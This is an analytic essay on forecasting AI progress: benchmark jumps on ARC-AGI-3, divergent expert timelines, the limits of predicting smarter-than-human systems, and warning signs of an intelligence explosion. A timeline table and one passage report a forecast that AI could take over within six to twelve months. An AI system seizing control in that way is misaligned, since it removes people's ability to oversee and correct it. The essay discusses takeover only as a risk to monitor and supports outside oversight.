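Events that a good forecaster gives a 4% chance should happen about once in 25 times, so a single miss doesn't prove that the model was bad. But Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause without reaching a firm conclusion, and they can't be sure that their revised forecasts avoid the same mistake.

Overall, this record is better than its reputation. Most of the errors were a year or two, or a factor of two, which is accurate enough to be useful for a new technology. But these forecasts cover a period when people still did most AI research, so they are weak evidence of how well anyone could predict a feedback loop.

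### A test that models mastered in months

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzle games that come without rules or a stated goal, so players have to work out what to do. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that people could solve all of its environments at launch, while leading models scored under 1%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in November, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

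In March, the score was under 1%, which gave forecasters no trend to extend. It then rose by more than 60 points in under six months. Anyone who extended that trend in September would have predicted too much progress, because the score rose by less than eight points in the next two and a half months. A new test can thus go from too hard to nearly too easy before forecasters learn much from it.

The score also depends on the test setup. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with an adapter made for its developer's models, about 30 points above its standard result. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled its score when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. With these settings, it finished all six levels of a game in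 which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. The model already had an ability that the standard test didn't reveal, so a low score is weak evidence that an ability is missing.

High scores are also limited evidence of what a system can do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, called the September result impressive. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he denied that it proves general intelligence and expected many failures on open-ended tasks in the real world. METR's later findings on tasks that need judgement support his view.

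### Why the experts' dates differ by decades

The broadest recent survey is Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which polled a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The median forecast is 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters for when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The AI must also be on sale, and a majority of the panel must agree that it exists.

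These dates assume that the milestone comes before 2100, which the median panellist thinks 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and a median date closer to the late 2050s.

The forecasts revised in November are much earlier. Lifland and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said earlier in the year that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expects it by 2030. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, who proposed the economic definition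 of take-off speed in 2018, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Earlier in 2026, the forecasting group Sentinel gave a median of 2039 for superintelligence.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs, and most of the panel agree | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |
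| Sentinel | AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2039, range 2028 to 2050, with no slowdown or catastrophe |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, with no deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI replaces all human AI researchers | likely in 2027, with no deliberate slowdown |
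| Mowshowitz | The same | somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano | Takeover by AI | possible within 6 to 12 months |

Christiano's date isn't comparable with the panel's, because AI could take over while it was still bad at some office jobs, or do every office job without taking over. But different milestones can't explain the whole gap, because Patel's milestone is at least as demanding as the panel's in most respects and his date is 20 years earlier.

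Timing explains a little more, because the institute ran its survey in April and May, months before METR's report. Even then, the panel was underestimating the pace. The median expert expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours. It reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. Experts also expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030. If the 80% horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, as the 50% horizon has recently, it passed eight hours in October 2026.

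A large panel may also be slow to change its mind. Over the nine months to May, the experts' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Individual forecasters revise their estimates much faster, so they respond sooner to real developments but are also more easily misled by news that turns out to be wrong.

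The November revisions are also less independent of one another than they look. Patel cites METR's report, and Lifland and colleagues call it the biggest reason for their change. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but several rely on the same recent data from Anthropic. METR said it would not be surprised if the total speed-up were 1.3-fold instead of twofold. If AI still accounted for 80% of the increase, it would be speeding up progress only about 1.2-fold, and much of the case for 2027 would disappear. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the revisions but worries that some people are overreacting, and he advises making plans that work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027.

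The main dispute is whether success on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to research as a whole. Sceptics point to the lack of progress on judgement. Patel quotes Toby Ord as observing that AI has begun to automate proofs, but there is very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians want new concepts and understanding, while AI companies mainly want a training recipe that works, which persistent searching through known ideas can find. Patel adds that researchers had most of the transformer's parts before 2017, and reports a friend's view that they could have put them together two years earlier.

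This is a good argument for expecting AI to find many improvements in methods, but a weaker one for expecting it to choose well which of them deserve a full-scale test. It is reasonable to expect automated AI research in the next few years, but "likely in 2027" relies too heavily on one company's data. The panel's date of 2050 seems too late, given how quickly events overtook its short-term forecasts.

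### What people could still foresee

In a 1993 essay on what he called the technological singularity, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that prediction fails once machines are more intelligent than people. Predicting everything a cleverer mind will do requires thinking of everything it will think of, and anyone who could do that would be just as clever. Vinge did estimate when such machines would arrive, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

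His argument is convincing about details but less so about outcomes. A beginner playing chess against a strong program can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. With a gap of 800 rating points, the program is a hundred-to-one favorite, and a wider gap raises those odds even as it makes the moves harder to guess. The result is predictable because the beginner knows the program plays to win. Developers who don't know their AI's goals can't predict outcomes this way.

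Physical limits hold whatever the AI's goals are. Ord notes that even an optimal reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge, could lose an unfair game, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. A cleverer designer also can't make concrete set instantly or finish a five-year drug trial in a month.

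Incentives also help with prediction. Whatever new weapon a country invents, its rivals will probably try to copy it, steal it or find a defence against it. Companies will adopt methods that cut their costs if the law allows them to. These predictions become less reliable as AI systems take over more decisions from people and organisations.

Some trends should also continue into the early part of a take-off. Chan and colleagues extend the growth of the time horizon and tentatively conclude that by mid-2028 AI could do AI research projects that take several months. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours. Starting from November's 27 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach 500 hours in early 2028. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would take until spring 2029. These dates are 14 months apart, a far smaller gap than the feedback equation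 gives. But Lifland and colleagues point out that nobody knows how long a time horizon AI would need to automate coding, or whether any finite one would be enough.

Inventions that nobody has thought of are much harder to allow for. A forecaster in 1925 could have extended the trend in aircraft speeds, and H. G. Wells had already put atomic bombs in a novel. But nobody could have warned of the risks of gene editing, because nobody knew that genes are made of DNA. People can also miss the dangers of an invention they already have. Chemists introduced CFCs around 1930 as safe refrigerants, and scientists didn't work out that they could destroy the ozone layer until 1974.

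Faster research would shorten the warning that a discovery gives. Nuclear fission was discovered in December 1938, six years and eight months before the bombing of Hiroshima. If a century of progress had been compressed into a decade, the gap would have been eight months. Governments can still prepare for a familiar type of danger without knowing which invention will cause it. For example, better ventilation and stocks of masks would help against any airborne virus, including one that nobody has designed yet. Such preparation would not help against an unfamiliar type of danger, as the damage CFCs did to the ozone layer once was.

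### Whether AI will make the public better informed

Foresight also depends on what the public can find out and understand, and AI will affect both. The Forecasting Research Institute asked whether AI would make people in the United States better or worse at making difficult decisions over the next 20 years. It found that 58% of experts expected people to get better, compared with 37% of the public. Another 39% of the public expected people to get worse. These are opinions about a distant future, but they show that experts and the public disagree about whether AI will help people cope with the changes it brings.

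There are good reasons for hope, because a model can explain a technical report to a legislator, find the error in a published graph or run a forecast under a hundred different assumptions. Newsroom America notes that people often misread METR's original time-horizon plot because its measures are complicated, and a model could prevent much of that by explaining them.

But if everyone asks the same model, they will share its mistakes. If 100 forecasters each miss a date by about ten years and their errors are independent, their average forecast will typically miss by about one year. If all 100 copy their answer from one model that is ten years off, the average will be ten years off too, and their agreement will look like strong evidence. AI also makes persuasive text very easy to produce, so a company or government could try to bury an inconvenient finding under plausible replies.

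Companies also influence first impressions of a model by choosing who gets early access. Marcus complains that enthusiasts got an early look at GPT-6 Astra and sceptics didn't. First impressions may therefore be too favourable, and when progress is fast, a model's successor may arrive before critics have finished testing it.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. Lifland and colleagues assume no deliberate slowdown, and in the same post they call for a pause. If companies agreed to pause and the predicted event did not happen in 2027, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the forecast had been wrong or had helped to prevent the event.

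### Which signs would give warning

The pace of software progress is the most direct sign of an intelligence explosion, but it gives a late warning. In the equation behind the 17-month example, the time the pace takes to double is 5/9 of the time it takes to rise tenfold, whatever the value of d. With the central estimate, the pace doubles after nine and a half months and has risen tenfold less than eight months later. If a review as long as METR's at Anthropic started on the day the pace doubled, it would end about five months before the tenfold rise. With a d of 0.8, it would end less than two months before that rise.

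There may be more warning than this, because the equation starts at full automation and the pace can rise earlier. METR's estimate of a doubled pace is for Anthropic, where people still lead most of the research. Signs of how close AI is to full automation are therefore more useful than signs of an explosion already under way.

| Sign | When it would appear | Who would see it first |
|---|---|---|
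| AI does well at judgement, such as designing evaluations that researchers want to use | Probably before full automation | Companies, then outside testers |
| AI does most research with only high-level supervision | Months before full automation, perhaps longer | Companies |
| Training cycles get much shorter | During the acceleration | Companies |
| Software progress speeds up with no extra staff or chips | During the acceleration | Companies |
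| Scores on public tests jump | After a company releases the model | Everyone |
| National productivity rises sharply | Probably after AI is far beyond human level | Everyone |

Better judgement is probably the best early sign. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, so a model that produced several good ones would be important news. Outsiders can run such tests on any released model, though experts must spend time scoring the results, and a company's internal models may already be better.

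The share of research that AI does can change quickly. At Anthropic it rose from 1% to 26% in five months, so a yearly report could miss most of the change. Patel cites a similar figure from OpenAI, where the 10% of researchers who used AI most went from about $1,000 of AI coding work a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. This measures how much AI they used, not what they achieved with it.

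Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for the later training on tasks with checkable answers. If those times stopped falling, the acceleration would probably level off. If they kept falling towards days, governments would have reason to worry even if test scores looked normal.

Outsiders can track chip orders, power use and hiring without a company's permission. Chip orders and power use would be poor indicators of a software explosion, which needs no new hardware. Hiring might be a better indicator, since a company with a Superhuman AI Researcher would have little reason to recruit human ones, but this warning would come late, after the system already existed.

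Chan and colleagues point out that most of the useful data exists only inside the companies, and existing rules don't require them to report it. Voluntary access like METR's at Anthropic helps, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, and no outsider has comparable figures from every leading company.

Early signs also produce false alarms. The speed-up that came with reasoning models in 2024 could have looked like the start of an explosion. Epoch AI identified it as a probable one-off shift only in April 2026, more than a year later. In the central example, the pace would have risen almost fourfold in 14 months.
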